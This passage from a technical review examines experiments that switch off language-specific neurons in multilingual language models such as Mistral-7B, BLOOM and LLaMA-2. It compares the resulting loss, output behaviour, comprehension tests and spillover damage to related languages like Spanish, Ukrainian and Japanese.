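| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5,017 | 1.82 | 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4,587 | 2.19 | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 9,175 | 3.37 | 29 |

The loss rises most for Chinese in Mistral-7B, by 8.58 nats, which multiplies perplexity by $e^{8.58}$, or about 5,300. This model chooses among 32,768 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would result in a loss of $\ln 32{,}768$, or 10.4 nats. By this measure, the altered model has lost almost all its ability to predict Chinese text, and it does worse than assigning equal probabilities if its original loss on Chinese was above 1.8 nats.

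Armstrong and colleagues describe a single pool of about 49,000 tokens for each language and mention no separate test text. If they chose and tested the neurons on the same text, the damage on other Chinese text could be somewhat smaller than reported. The set of Chinese neurons probably also includes some used for Japanese, which was not in the comparison.

### Which languages lose the most

Averages hide large differences between languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports the effects of zeroing the neurons LAPE identified in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Switching off 850 Japanese neurons raised the loss on Japanese by 3.19 nats, and switching off 241 Vietnamese neurons raised the loss on Vietnamese by 2.79 nats, multiplying perplexity by 16. But switching off 530 Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by only 0.15 nats, and switching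 off 90 English neurons raised the loss on English by 0.004 nats.

This may be because languages with little training text depend on fewer neurons. *Converging to a Lingua Franca* (Zeng, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of removal on the seven-billion-parameter version of BLOOM. The researchers gave the model Bible verses and looked for neurons that behave similarly on different verses in the same language. The next table combines their results with each language's share of BLOOM's training text, as listed by Tang and colleagues.

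| Language | Share of training text | Neurons switched off | Rise in perplexity | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 33.7% | 3.2% | 22% | 0.20 |
| Chinese | 18.1% | 6.3% | 47% | 0.39 |
| French | 14.5% | 2.9% | 20% | 0.18 |
| Spanish | 12.2% | 1.5% | 17% | 0.16 |
| Vietnamese | 3.0% | 9.3% | 83% | 0.60 |
| Indonesian | 1.4% | 3.1% | 1,498% | 2.77 |

Switching off a random 10 percent of the neurons raised perplexity by 10 to 13 percent in every language. Switching off a language's own neurons damaged Indonesian by far the most. Indonesian had the least training text, although its set of neurons is about the same size as those for English and French. The pattern was similar in SmolLM3-3B, a smaller multilingual model that doesn't officially support Vietnamese or Indonesian. Zeroing LAPE's neurons in that model damaged Vietnamese more than any other language tested (1.91 nats).

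The small losses for French and Spanish may come partly from how Zeng and colleagues selected neurons. They selected a neuron for a language only if its score for that language was more than two standard deviations above its mean over nine languages. Suppose a neuron scores 1 for both French and Spanish and 0 for the other seven. Its mean is 0.22 and its standard deviation is 0.42, so its French score is only 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The rule excludes this neuron and any other that two languages share equally. Neurons that French shares equally with Spanish or Portuguese therefore stay on when the French neurons are switched off, while Indonesian has no close relative among the nine.

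Script probably matters too. Gurgurov and colleagues found more specialized neurons for languages with non-Latin scripts. In BLOOM, deactivation raised perplexity by 309 percent for Arabic and 220 percent for Hindi. Script can't be the whole explanation, though, since Indonesian and Vietnamese both use the Latin alphabet.

### How many neurons it takes

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the share of neurons they switched off, from 0.5 to 20 percent. They give the most detail for Chinese in Mistral-7B. The last row follows from their statement that switching off 2 percent of neurons does 91.6 percent as much damage as switching off 20 percent.

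| Share switched off | Neurons | Added loss (nats) | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,293 | 6.09 | 440 |
| 2% | 9,175 | 8.58 | 5,300 |
| 5% | 22,937 | 9.03 | 8,400 |
| 20% | 91,750 | 9.37 | 11,700 |

Switching off the first 2,293 neurons causes about two thirds of the damage. Going from 2 to 5 percent of neurons adds only 0.45 nats, and switching off the next 69,000 adds 0.34. Some of this levelling off may come from subtracting the random control, because random damage usually grows as more neurons are switched off. The net figure can therefore stay flat while the model's total loss on Chinese keeps rising.

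Armstrong and colleagues give two different figures for the share of the maximum damage reached when 2 percent of the neurons are switched off. In their introduction, they give about 94 percent across all languages and models, but in their results section they give an average of 72 percent. The lower figure fits their data better. They report that the damage levels off earlier for Chinese and Spanish than for English and code in every model, yet even Chinese in Mistral-7B reaches only 91.6 percent. For the average to be 94 percent, the damage in most other cases would have to level off even earlier than it does there. If the average is 72 percent, more than a quarter of the damage typically comes from neurons beyond the first 2 percent, so the neurons that matter are less concentrated than the introduction suggests.

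DLN shows similar diminishing returns. Loosening its cutoff in SmolLM3-3B increased the number of selected neurons from 3,885 to 12,444, counting those shared by several languages. But the average damage from switching off the neurons belonging to one language rose only from 1.47 to 1.64 nats.

### Whether larger models lose more

Armstrong and colleagues found that the average damage rises with model size, from 1.82 nats at 1.5 billion parameters to 3.37 at seven billion. They conclude that larger models rely more on language-specific neurons. Three models are weak evidence for this, especially since they come from different companies and have different training data and tokenizers. Qwen2.5, the smallest, comes from Alibaba and was probably trained on much more Chinese text than the other two. Switching off 0.5 percent of its neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 0.57 nats, compared with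 6.09 in Mistral-7B.

Chinese also accounts for most of Mistral-7B's high average of 3.37 nats over four domains. It contributes 8.58 of the total 13.48 nats. The other three domains average only 1.63 nats, less than the smallest model's average over all four.

Other studies show no clear trend with model size either. Zeroing LAPE's neurons raised the loss on the target language by an average of 0.56 nats in SmolLM3-3B, 1.38 in Qwen3-4B and 0.41 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the loss rose least in the largest model. In a more informative comparison within one model family, averaging the gate values of DLN's English neurons raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47 nats in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.49 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Intervening on LAPE's English neurons had a greater effect in the larger model, but even there the loss rose by only 0.23 nats. Size may have some effect, but these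 results don't separate it from differences in training data and in the method of selecting neurons.

### What the model writes instead

Tang and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 70B, in the simplified characters used in mainland China, to imagine reaching the summit of Mount Everest and to describe its feelings and the view. The unmodified model answered in simplified characters. With its Chinese neurons switched off, it began in traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, then repeated its opening sentence in English and returned to traditional characters. It also spelled parts of the mountain's Chinese name in Latin letters. The answer still made sense and still described the climber's excitement. In this example, the model seems to have lost more of its ability to write simplified characters than of its ability to write Chinese in general.

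Zeng and colleagues collected outputs that are more badly broken. They gave BLOOM and LLaMA-2 7B three Bible verses in each language and let the models continue for 64 tokens. With the Chinese neurons off, much of the output was malformed or incomplete UTF-8. UTF-8, the standard way to store characters as bytes, uses three bytes for most Chinese characters. A model can write these bytes one at a time, but if one is wrong or missing, no valid character appears. BLOOM's continuation of one verse was completely blank, and LLaMA-2 continued another with a long row of ones.

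Zeng and colleagues overstate the collapse when they say that both models failed to produce correct Chinese characters. BLOOM continued one verse in readable Chinese, with a passage about resting on the seventh day and starting to create life on the eighth. Some broken characters may also come from stopping the output after 64 tokens, which can cut a character in half. A few Chinese outputs end in a broken character even when the English or French neurons were deactivated instead.

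When Zeng and colleagues switched off BLOOM's French neurons, the model ended up writing in Spanish on all three French prompts. One continuation changes from French to Spanish mid-sentence, right after "de la", which is correct in both languages: "la création de la tierra fue obra de Dios" (the creation of the earth was the work of God). With its French neurons off, LLaMA-2 did worse. It answered one prompt with a few lines about the Earth and a fairy-inhabited moon that it called "La Luna", the Spanish name, and another by repeating "1,2". But the unmodified LLaMA-2 had already answered one of the French prompts with a list of invented footnotes, so deactivation doesn't explain all of the nonsense.

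English held up much better. With their English neurons off, both models still wrote grammatical English, though LLaMA-2 tended to repeat the same sentence.

### Why ratings and perplexity can disagree

A ten-point scale and perplexity could give very different impressions of the same intervention. A fall from 4.30 to 2.46 on the scale sounds moderate, while a 5,300-fold rise in perplexity sounds like total loss. The experiments behind these two figures also differ in other ways, since they used different models and Armstrong and colleagues switched off a larger share of the neurons.

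The unmodified models in these studies often start near the minimum rating, so their ratings can't fall far. Le and Li found Vietnamese neurons in the base version of LLaMA-2 7B, and switching them off lowered its rating from 1.93 to 1.71. Switching off the same neurons in the chat version lowered its rating from 7.01 to 4.94. That drop was almost ten times as large, probably in part because the chat version started further above the minimum.

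GPT-4's ratings also seem to depend little on whether the answer is in the right language. The unmodified LLaMA-2 70B answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian only 40 percent of the time. When Tang and colleagues increased the activity of its Indonesian neurons, that share rose to 99 percent, but the rating rose only from 4.16 to 4.28. A model that loses Indonesian but answers well in English might therefore keep most of its rating.

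Loss is much more sensitive to the damage than the quality of the model's own answers, because it is measured on every token of a fixed text. Suppose deactivation leaves nine tenths of the tokens as likely as before but makes the rest 20,000 times less likely. Each affected token adds 9.9 nats, so the average loss rises by about one nat and perplexity nearly triples. This could happen if the model rarely produces certain simplified characters after deactivation. When it writes its own answer, it can use traditional characters or English words instead, and the reader may still understand it.

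Switching off BLOOM's French neurons raised its perplexity on French by only 20 percent, or 0.18 nats, yet the model stopped writing French. In the perplexity test, the model predicts each token after reading genuine French, which makes more French very likely. When it writes freely, its first Spanish words become part of the text it continues and make more Spanish likely. A small change in the probabilities can therefore change the language of the whole answer, even if the model can still read the French prompt.

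## Can the model still understand a language it can no longer write?

After Zeng and colleagues switched off BLOOM's French neurons, the model continued French prompts in Spanish, but we can't tell from this whether it still understood the French. People often understand a language better than they speak it, and a model might likewise still be able to read French after losing the ability to write it.

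Text loss alone can't distinguish the two. To predict the next word of a French text, the model has to follow the text so far and then favour the right French word. Ignoring words that exist in several languages, the surprise splits into two parts:

$$-\ln p(\text{word}) = -\ln p(\text{French}) - \ln p(\text{word} \mid \text{French})$$

Suppose a model normally puts 95 percent of its probability on French words. If an intervention cuts this to 5 percent, the loss rises by $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.94 nats, even if the relative probabilities of the French words stay the same. The loss rises by the same amount if the model still puts 95 percent on French words but can no longer follow the text, and so gives the right word a nineteenth of its former probability.

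### Where the neurons sit

A neuron's layer is a first clue to what it does. Neurons in the early layers can change how the model interprets its input, while those in the last few layers can affect little except the choice of the next token.

Tang and colleagues found LLaMA-2's language-specific neurons mainly in the first and last layers, which suggested that some help with reading and others with writing. In newer models, most of these neurons are in the later layers. Gurgurov and colleagues applied LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers (numbered 0 to 31), and found most of the neurons in layers 17 to 28 and few in the first 16. Mistral-Nemo and two Aya Expanse models showed similar patterns.

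*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of language-specific neurons in each layer for the same Llama model and seven languages that Tang and colleagues used. Adding up the counts, with a neuron counted once for each language whose list it is on, gives 68 percent in the last eight layers, 23 percent in the eight before those, and 9 percent in the first half of the model.

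Armstrong and colleagues found that Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers of their three chat models, while English and code neurons were spread evenly across layers. They suggest that instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, moved the early language processing into parts that all languages share. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model that Gurgurov and colleagues tested never had instruction tuning. Tang and colleagues also found language neurons concentrated in the late layers of BLOOM, an older model trained on many languages. Gurgurov and colleagues think architecture or the mix of training data may explain the difference.

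The position of the language-specific neurons in late layers suggests that switching them off should harm writing more than reading. But the lists of language-specific neurons would leave out any neuron that helps the model read every language, whatever layer it is in.

### Reading in and writing out

Zhao and colleagues proposed that a model handles a non-English question in three stages. The early layers convert the text into a form that all languages share, the middle layers work out the answer in that form, and the last layers translate the answer into the language of the question.

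They based this on the hidden states between layers. At each layer, they converted the hidden states directly into vocabulary tokens, which the model normally does only after the last layer, and used a language detector to identify each token's language. With non-English questions, the tokens were mostly non-English in the early layers, mostly English in the middle, and mostly non-English again at the end. Gurgurov and colleagues used a similar technique on Llama-3.1-8B and found that tokens in the target language appeared mainly in layers 25 to 30.

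English tokens in the middle layers don't prove that the model translates everything into English. The nearest token to a shared concept may be English because the model saw so much English in training. In a version of Llama trained further on Chinese, Zhao and colleagues found mostly Chinese tokens in the middle layers, whatever the language of the question.

Tezuka and Inoue (2025) provide more direct evidence for a shared form in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*. They compared the hidden states for the same 1,000 sentences in five languages. In the early layers of LLaMA3-8B, each language formed its own cluster. The clusters moved closer together towards the middle layers and separated again near the end. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, while Japanese and Korean never fully merged with it.

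If this account is right, an experimenter could in principle damage the output stage alone. The model would then understand a French question and find the answer, but fail to put it into French.

### Switching off one stage at a time

Zhao and colleagues tested the three stages by switching off a language's neurons in only some of the layers. They used XQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are short stretches of an accompanying passage. They switched off the neurons for German, Chinese and Spanish, one language at a time, including rows and columns of the attention matrices, and tested the model in both that language and English. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three languages.

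| Neurons switched off | Vicuna, target language | Vicuna, English | Mistral, target language | Mistral, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 57.5 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| Early layers | 46.0 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 56.2 |
| Middle layers | 38.6 | 40.9 | 47.0 | 53.2 |
| Last layers | 52.8 | 57.9 | 54.6 | 56.4 |
| Random, early layers | 53.9 | 57.8 | 55.5 | 58.1 |

Switching off a language's neurons in the early layers lowers accuracy in that language by 7 to 8 points and barely affects English. This fits the idea that those neurons help the model read. Switching off the neurons in the middle layers also lowers English accuracy, severely in Vicuna. The Spanish neurons account for most of that drop. When those in the middle layers were switched off, Vicuna's English accuracy fell by 28 points, slightly more than its Spanish accuracy fell.

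The boundaries between the stages are less firm than they look in the table. Zhao and colleagues chose them by trying several cutoffs on the Chinese part of XQuAD and keeping those that harmed Chinese most and English least. In Vicuna, switching off the Chinese neurons in the first six layers lowered the score on Chinese questions by only 0.4 points, but switching them off in the first eight lowered it by 10.6. The Chinese result is therefore partly a product of the choice of cutoff. German and Spanish are a fairer test because they weren't used to choose the cutoffs. In Vicuna, their scores fell by 9.6 and 3.2 points.

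The small effect of the last layers (only two in Vicuna and three in Mistral) is harder to interpret, because switching off their neurons didn't stop the models from writing. On the news summaries described earlier, it lowered Vicuna's average score outside English only from 26.6 to 25.7, whereas switching off the neurons in all layers had brought the score close to zero. So no model tested on XQuAD had lost its ability to write the language.

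The models did not stop understanding the target languages either. With the early neurons switched off, Vicuna kept about 85 percent of its accuracy in those languages. It may have understood most of what it read, or may have found some answers by matching words in the question to words in the passage.

### Neurons that carry text into the shared form

Tezuka and Inoue looked for the individual neurons that move hidden states between a language's own cluster and the shared one. For each sentence $k$, they took the hidden state $h_k$ just before a feed-forward layer, added the contribution $c_k$ of a single neuron, and checked whether the result was closer to a target point $C$:

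$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\cos(h_k + c_k,\; C) - \cos(h_k,\; C)\Big]$$

Here $\cos$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The researchers searched layers 1 to 20 for inward neurons, which bring text into the shared form, and set $C$ to the average hidden state of English sentences and their translations. They searched layers 21 to 32 for outward neurons and set $C$ to the average hidden state of the target language. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of each type for Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian, or about 0.2 percent of the model.

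Normally, an English sentence and its translation have more similar hidden states in the middle layers than two unrelated sentences do. Switching off the inward neurons removed most of this difference, while switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. The inward neurons therefore seem to help the model recognize that two sentences have the same meaning.

Most inward neurons are not specific to one language. The Dutch and Italian sets contain 1,000 neurons each and share about 857, for a Jaccard index (shared neurons divided by all distinct neurons in the two sets) of 0.75. Even Japanese and Dutch share about 560. The outward sets overlap less, with Dutch and Italian sharing about 675 neurons and Japanese and Dutch about 375, and their activity depends more on the language of the text. This makes sense if the model converts all languages into the same shared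 form on the way in, then converts that form into different ones on the way out.

If languages share most of the neurons they need for reading, that would also explain why LAPE finds so few neurons in the early layers of newer models. LAPE selects neurons by differences between languages, so it would mostly pick neurons for writing. Switching those off could leave comprehension largely intact, and removing comprehension of one language would mean damaging neurons that other languages rely on.

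To test whether inward neurons matter for answering questions, Tezuka and Inoue used MKQA, a set of factual questions in 26 languages. They selected the questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered fairly well, meaning its F1 score (word overlap with the reference answer) was above 0.5, and switched off the inward neurons.

| Language | Original F1 | Change, inward neurons off | Change, random neurons off |
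|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

The deactivation hurt Italian and Dutch the most, and far more than the random control did. This is surprising because both languages start out close to English, so they should depend least on neurons that carry text towards it. Tezuka and Inoue also found that Italian and Dutch sentences stayed somewhat closer to their English translations after the deactivation. Perhaps the inward neurons also do something else that answering in Italian or Dutch requires. The test didn't include English, which would have shown whether the damage was general.

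### Exam questions in three languages

Le and Li tested comprehension in LLaMA-2 7B with multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to pick an option. They used English exam questions from MMLU, Chinese exam questions from C-Eval, and Vietnamese questions about short passages from Belebele. They zeroed neurons chosen by LAPE, neurons chosen by CRANE (their own relevance-based method), or an equal number of neurons chosen at random. The table gives the share of correct answers.

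| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.347 | 0.372 | |
| LAPE, English | 0.458 | 0.335 | 0.371 | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 0.459 | 0.341 | 0.378 | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.455 | 0.338 | 0.383 | 0.000 |
| CRANE, English | 0.348 | 0.280 | 0.281 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 0.437 | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.078 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 0.352 | 0.282 | 0.223 | 0.475 |
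| Random, for English | 0.425 | 0.318 | 0.368 | 0.127 |
| Random, for Chinese | 0.438 | 0.317 | 0.360 | 0.153 |
| Random, for Vietnamese | 0.449 | 0.327 | 0.360 | 0.060 |

Switching off LAPE's neurons barely changes the scores. Switching off CRANE's Vietnamese neurons lowers the Vietnamese score from 0.372 to 0.223, but it also lowers the English score from 0.458 to 0.352. Switching off CRANE's Chinese neurons hurts Vietnamese and English more than Chinese, and switching off a random set of the same size hurts Chinese more than switching off CRANE's set does. Le and Li nevertheless state that CRANE beats the random control in every language.

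LangSpec-F1 is their summary of how well the damage is targeted. Its precision compares the drop in the target language with the largest drop in any other language, and its recall is the fraction of the original score that the target language lost. For CRANE's Vietnamese neurons, the drop is 0.149 in Vietnamese and 0.106 in English, the worst-hit other language:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.149}{0.149 + 0.106} = 0.58, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{0.149}{0.372} = 0.40$$

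$$\text{LangSpec-F1} = \frac{2 \times 0.58 \times 0.40}{0.58 + 0.40} \approx 0.47$$

LangSpec-F1 can be high even when the damage is not selective. If all three languages had dropped by 0.149, precision would be 0.5 and LangSpec-F1 would still be 0.44. If the model had scored zero on every test, LangSpec-F1 for Vietnamese would be 0.62, higher than any result in the table.

The scores are also hard to interpret because each question has four options, so a model that understands nothing should score about 0.25 by guessing. The unmodified model scores only 0.12 above that in Vietnamese and 0.10 in Chinese. Switching off CRANE's Vietnamese neurons removes the whole Vietnamese margin above 0.25, but also two thirds of the Chinese margin and half of the English one. That looks more like general damage than the loss of Vietnamese. The tests also differ between languages, so a drop on a reading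 test in one language and a drop on an exam in another may have different causes.

The result was clearer in the chat version of the same model. Switching off the same Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score from 0.407 to 0.287, while English fell only from 0.472 to 0.443 and Chinese from 0.349 to 0.328. This is the best sign of a selective loss on a reading test in these experiments, although Le and Li give no random control for the chat model.

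### A model that answers "A"

A model can also fail a multiple-choice test because it has started to choose one letter more often than the others. Zhang and colleagues removed the weights they had linked to Arabic from LLaMA-2 7B and tested it on ArabicMMLU, a set of Arabic exam questions. Accuracy fell from 25.6 to 1.5 percent. When they removed the Vietnamese weights instead, accuracy was 26.7 percent, so the damage was specific to the Arabic weights.

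An accuracy of 1.5 percent is far worse than guessing, so a loss of comprehension alone can't explain it. Over the full set of questions, the model's average probability for option "A" had risen from 0.36 to 0.64. The accuracy figures come from a filtered test that excludes every question whose correct answer is "A". A model that always answers "A" would score zero on this test, whether or not it understands Arabic.

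The model might have chosen "A" because it no longer understood the questions, or the removal might have directly disturbed its choice of letter. The starting score of 25.6 percent doesn't help decide between these explanations, because guessing among four options would give about the same score. Zhang and colleagues also had the model continue a sentence about the number of days and months in a year. Without the Arabic weights, it produced repetitive nonsense in Arabic but still completed the English and Chinese versions correctly. This shows that the model could no longer write Arabic properly, but not whether it understood the Arabic sentence.

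Armstrong and colleagues found a related problem in a pilot experiment. When they gave models full multiple-choice prompts, the hidden states at the last token grouped by the letter the model was about to choose instead of by the question's subject, so they removed the answer options before looking for subject-specific neurons. Shuffling the options and averaging accuracy over the orders would reduce the effect of a model's preference for a particular letter.

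### Reading tests that need no writing

Mondal and colleagues provide a better comparison, though they weren't trying to remove a language. They wanted to know whether changing language-specific neurons would help a model apply a skill learned in English to other languages. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on a task in English, then tested them in other languages while changing those languages' neurons. In one condition, they set the neurons to zero.

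The experiment used two tasks. In XNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. It picks one of three labels, so it doesn't have to write anything in the tested language. In XQuAD, it has to answer a question in words. Both tasks included Vietnamese and Hindi, and the table shows the effect of zeroing the neurons LAPE identified for each language.

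| Model and language | XNLI accuracy, before | XNLI accuracy, after | XQuAD F1, before | XQuAD F1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.8 | 73.5 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 75.0 | 74.4 | 64.1 | 49.9 |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.2 | 74.6 | 45.0 |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 76.1 | 74.9 | 66.9 | 51.7 |

Zeroing the neurons clearly raises the models' perplexity in the language, but it lowers their XNLI scores by only about one point on average. Since guessing would give only 33 percent, these models still understand a great deal of Vietnamese and Hindi. Their XQuAD scores fall by about 16 points on average. For Chinese, the share of Llama's answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 56 to 33 percent. Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing the neurons doesn't significantly hurt performance, which is true of XNLI but not of XQuAD.

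The gap between the two tasks fits the idea that LAPE's neurons matter more for writing than for reading, but doesn't prove it. XQuAD also requires closer reading, because the model has to find one detail in a long passage, while XNLI involves only two sentences. Without a random control, general damage could also explain some of the fall on XQuAD.

XNLI can detect a severe loss of comprehension. Mondal and colleagues also chose neurons by how often their values were unusually high, and set those neurons to the 10th percentile of their normal range. Mistral Nemo's accuracy in Vietnamese then fell from 80.5 to 40.7 percent, close to guessing. Zeroing the same neurons lowered it only to 79.8 percent, so the model could read Vietnamese without their contribution. The misleadingly low values apparently caused the larger drop.

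Gurgurov and colleagues came close to testing comprehension directly. They asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions in 21 languages, switching off the neurons for the language of the question and activating those for another language. When asked in Russian where it was from, the model answered in German that it came from Germany. When asked its name in French, it gave a Korean name in Korean. In both cases, it plainly understood the question with the neurons for that language switched off.

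The overall success rate was 55 percent at best, but that rate measures only whether the answer was in the intended language, so an irrelevant answer in good German would have counted as a success. Six everyday questions are also too few and too easy to show how much comprehension survives.

### A test of lost comprehension

A convincing experiment would vary the language of the question and the language of the answer separately. For Vietnamese, this gives four conditions, each of which can fail for different reasons:

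| | Answer in English | Answer in Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| **Question in English** | General damage | Lost writing or general damage |
| **Question in Vietnamese** | Lost reading or general damage | Any of these |

If deactivation removes only the ability to write Vietnamese, the model should still answer Vietnamese questions in English but fail to answer English questions in Vietnamese. If it removes only the ability to read Vietnamese, the pattern should reverse. In both cases, the model should answer English questions in English as well as before.

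Belebele would suit this test well because it has the same passages and questions in 122 language variants. The model could read a passage and question in Vietnamese and choose among answer options in English, in shuffled order. Before any neurons are switched off, it should score far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, unlike LLaMA-2 7B, so that a drop would be visible. Names and numbers can reveal the answer even in an unfamiliar language, so the researchers would also need the model's score in a language it never learned. Comprehension of Vietnamese would count as gone only if the score fell to that level, while switching off randomly chosen neurons left it nearly unchanged.

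## What happens to the other languages?

Switching off one language's neurons can leave the other languages almost untouched, harm only the most similar ones, or damage every language. The result depends on how researchers choose the neurons, and the reported harm also depends on which other languages they test.

### Damage that stays in one language

Armstrong and colleagues report the cleanest results. They switched off the neurons for one of four domains (English, Spanish, Chinese and code) and measured the loss on the other three. After they subtracted the random control, the average change in that loss was −0.012 nats in Qwen2.5-1.5B, −0.060 in Llama-3.2-3B and +0.006 in Mistral-7B. Switching off Mistral's Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats and the loss on English by 0.013.

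The negative averages mean that switching off the chosen neurons harmed the other languages less than switching off random neurons did, not that those languages improved. This makes sense because a random set includes some neurons that every language uses, while the Chinese set favours neurons that are fairly inactive on everything else. A net figure near zero therefore means about as much harm as switching off random neurons would cause.

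The sets of neurons also barely overlap. Spanish and Chinese in Mistral-7B overlap the most, sharing about 53 of the 9,175 neurons in each set (a Jaccard index of 0.0029). Two random sets of that size would share about 183. The overlap is below chance at least partly because a neuron's four shares add up to 1, so a high share for Spanish leaves less for Chinese. A small overlap doesn't guarantee selective damage. Armstrong and colleagues chose neurons for academic subjects in the same way, and most of those sets overlapped just as little, but switching off one subject's neurons lowered accuracy in the other subjects by at least two fifths as much as in that subject.

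Reading tests can also show a loss mainly in the targeted language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports scores on Belebele, where the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B answers 47 percent of questions correctly. Averaging the gate values of a language's DLN neurons lowered the model's score in that language by 4.9 points on average. The average score in the other languages hardly changed, and none of them lost more than 2.4 points.

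### Damage to similar languages

The ratings that Tang and colleagues collected for LLaMA-2 70B are much less clean. Each entry below is the change in GPT-4's rating from the unmodified model.

| Neurons switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
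| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |
| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |

Switching off the French neurons lowers the Spanish rating from 3.51 to 2.29. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowers the French rating more than it lowers the Spanish rating. Perplexity follows a similar pattern. As Tang and colleagues increased their selection from 1 percent of the model's neurons towards 10 percent, switching off the French ones damaged French more and also hurt Spanish, but had limited effects on the other languages.

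Chinese and Japanese share about a quarter of their neurons, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the characters the two languages have in common. Switching off the Japanese neurons lowers the Chinese rating by more than a point, but switching off the Chinese neurons hurts Japanese no more than it hurts Spanish.

Similarity between languages can't explain all the harm. The average drop in an untargeted language is 0.63 points, nearly half the average drop in a targeted one. Leaving out the French–Spanish and Chinese–Japanese pairs reduces the untargeted average only to 0.55.

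Zhang and colleagues provide a better test of similarity because they removed the weights they had linked to each of six languages and measured perplexity in 11. When they removed the Russian weights from LLaMA-2 7B, perplexity rose from 12.1 to 41.4 on Russian and from 9.4 to 22.6 on Ukrainian. It rose by only 2 to 10 percent on the other nine languages. The next table gives their results in added nats.

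| Weights removed | Target language | Similar languages | Worst-hit other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 2.99 | Persian 1.90 | Ukrainian 0.18 |
| Vietnamese | 1.56 | none tested | Persian 0.11 |
| Spanish | 1.33 | Italian 0.60, Portuguese 0.56 | Russian 0.09 |
| Russian | 1.23 | Ukrainian 0.88 | Italian 0.09 |
| Korean | 0.97 | Japanese 0.32 | Persian 0.15 |
| Chinese | 0.34 | Japanese 0.17 | Arabic 0.13 |

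Similarity here can come from script, vocabulary or grammar, not just common ancestry. Persian belongs to the same language family as Russian and Spanish, but it uses the Arabic script and has borrowed many Arabic words. Japanese and Korean have different scripts but similar grammar. A common script isn't enough by itself. Spanish and Vietnamese both use the Latin alphabet, but removing the Spanish weights raised the loss on Vietnamese by only 0.05 nats.

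The selection method didn't protect Ukrainian, but that can't be the only reason Ukrainian was damaged. The method didn't protect Italian, Portuguese, Persian or Japanese either, and those languages lost less than 0.1 nats when the Russian weights were removed. Choosing the weights from ten times as much text made the damage to both Russian and Ukrainian worse.

### How the choice of test languages changes the result

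A damage matrix can only show harm to the languages in its columns. If Zhang and colleagues had tested only the six languages they used to choose weights, removing Russian would have looked very selective. The loss rose by 1.23 nats on Russian and by an average of 0.04 on the other five, a ratio of 30 to 1. Adding one column for Ukrainian reduces the ratio to about 7 to 1, with the same model and the same weights removed.

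The clean results of Armstrong and colleagues don't necessarily contradict these findings, because the team didn't test any close relative of Spanish, such as Portuguese or Italian, or any language that shares characters with Chinese, such as Japanese. They expect languages whose text overlaps heavily with English to have less distinct sets of neurons, but didn't test this.

Researchers can also limit the damage to other languages by not switching off shared neurons. When Zeng and colleagues switched off BLOOM's French neurons, perplexity rose by only 2 percent on Spanish and Portuguese. Their selection rule excludes neurons that several languages share equally. But perplexity on French rose by only 20 percent, so sparing the related languages may have left much of the model's French in place.

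### Removing Chinese without Japanese

Chinese is the clearest example of this trade-off. Of the 403 neurons that DLN linked to Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B, 376 (93 percent) also belong to at least one other language, and 232 belong to Chinese and Japanese alone. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* reports that averaging the gate values of the 27 neurons that belong only to Chinese raised the loss on Chinese by just 0.009 nats. Doing the same to the 232 neurons shared only with Japanese raised the loss on Chinese by 1.24 nats, but also raised the loss on Japanese by 0.92.

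Japanese is easier to separate. Averaging the gate values of its own neurons raised the loss on Japanese by 1.60 nats. Across the single-language sets of all seven languages, the loss on other languages rose by an average of only 0.006 nats. The model can apparently lose much of its Japanese while keeping its Chinese, but DLN found no way to remove Chinese while keeping Japanese. The writing systems may explain this. Japanese text shares many characters with Chinese, but it also uses two scripts of its own that never appear in Chinese.

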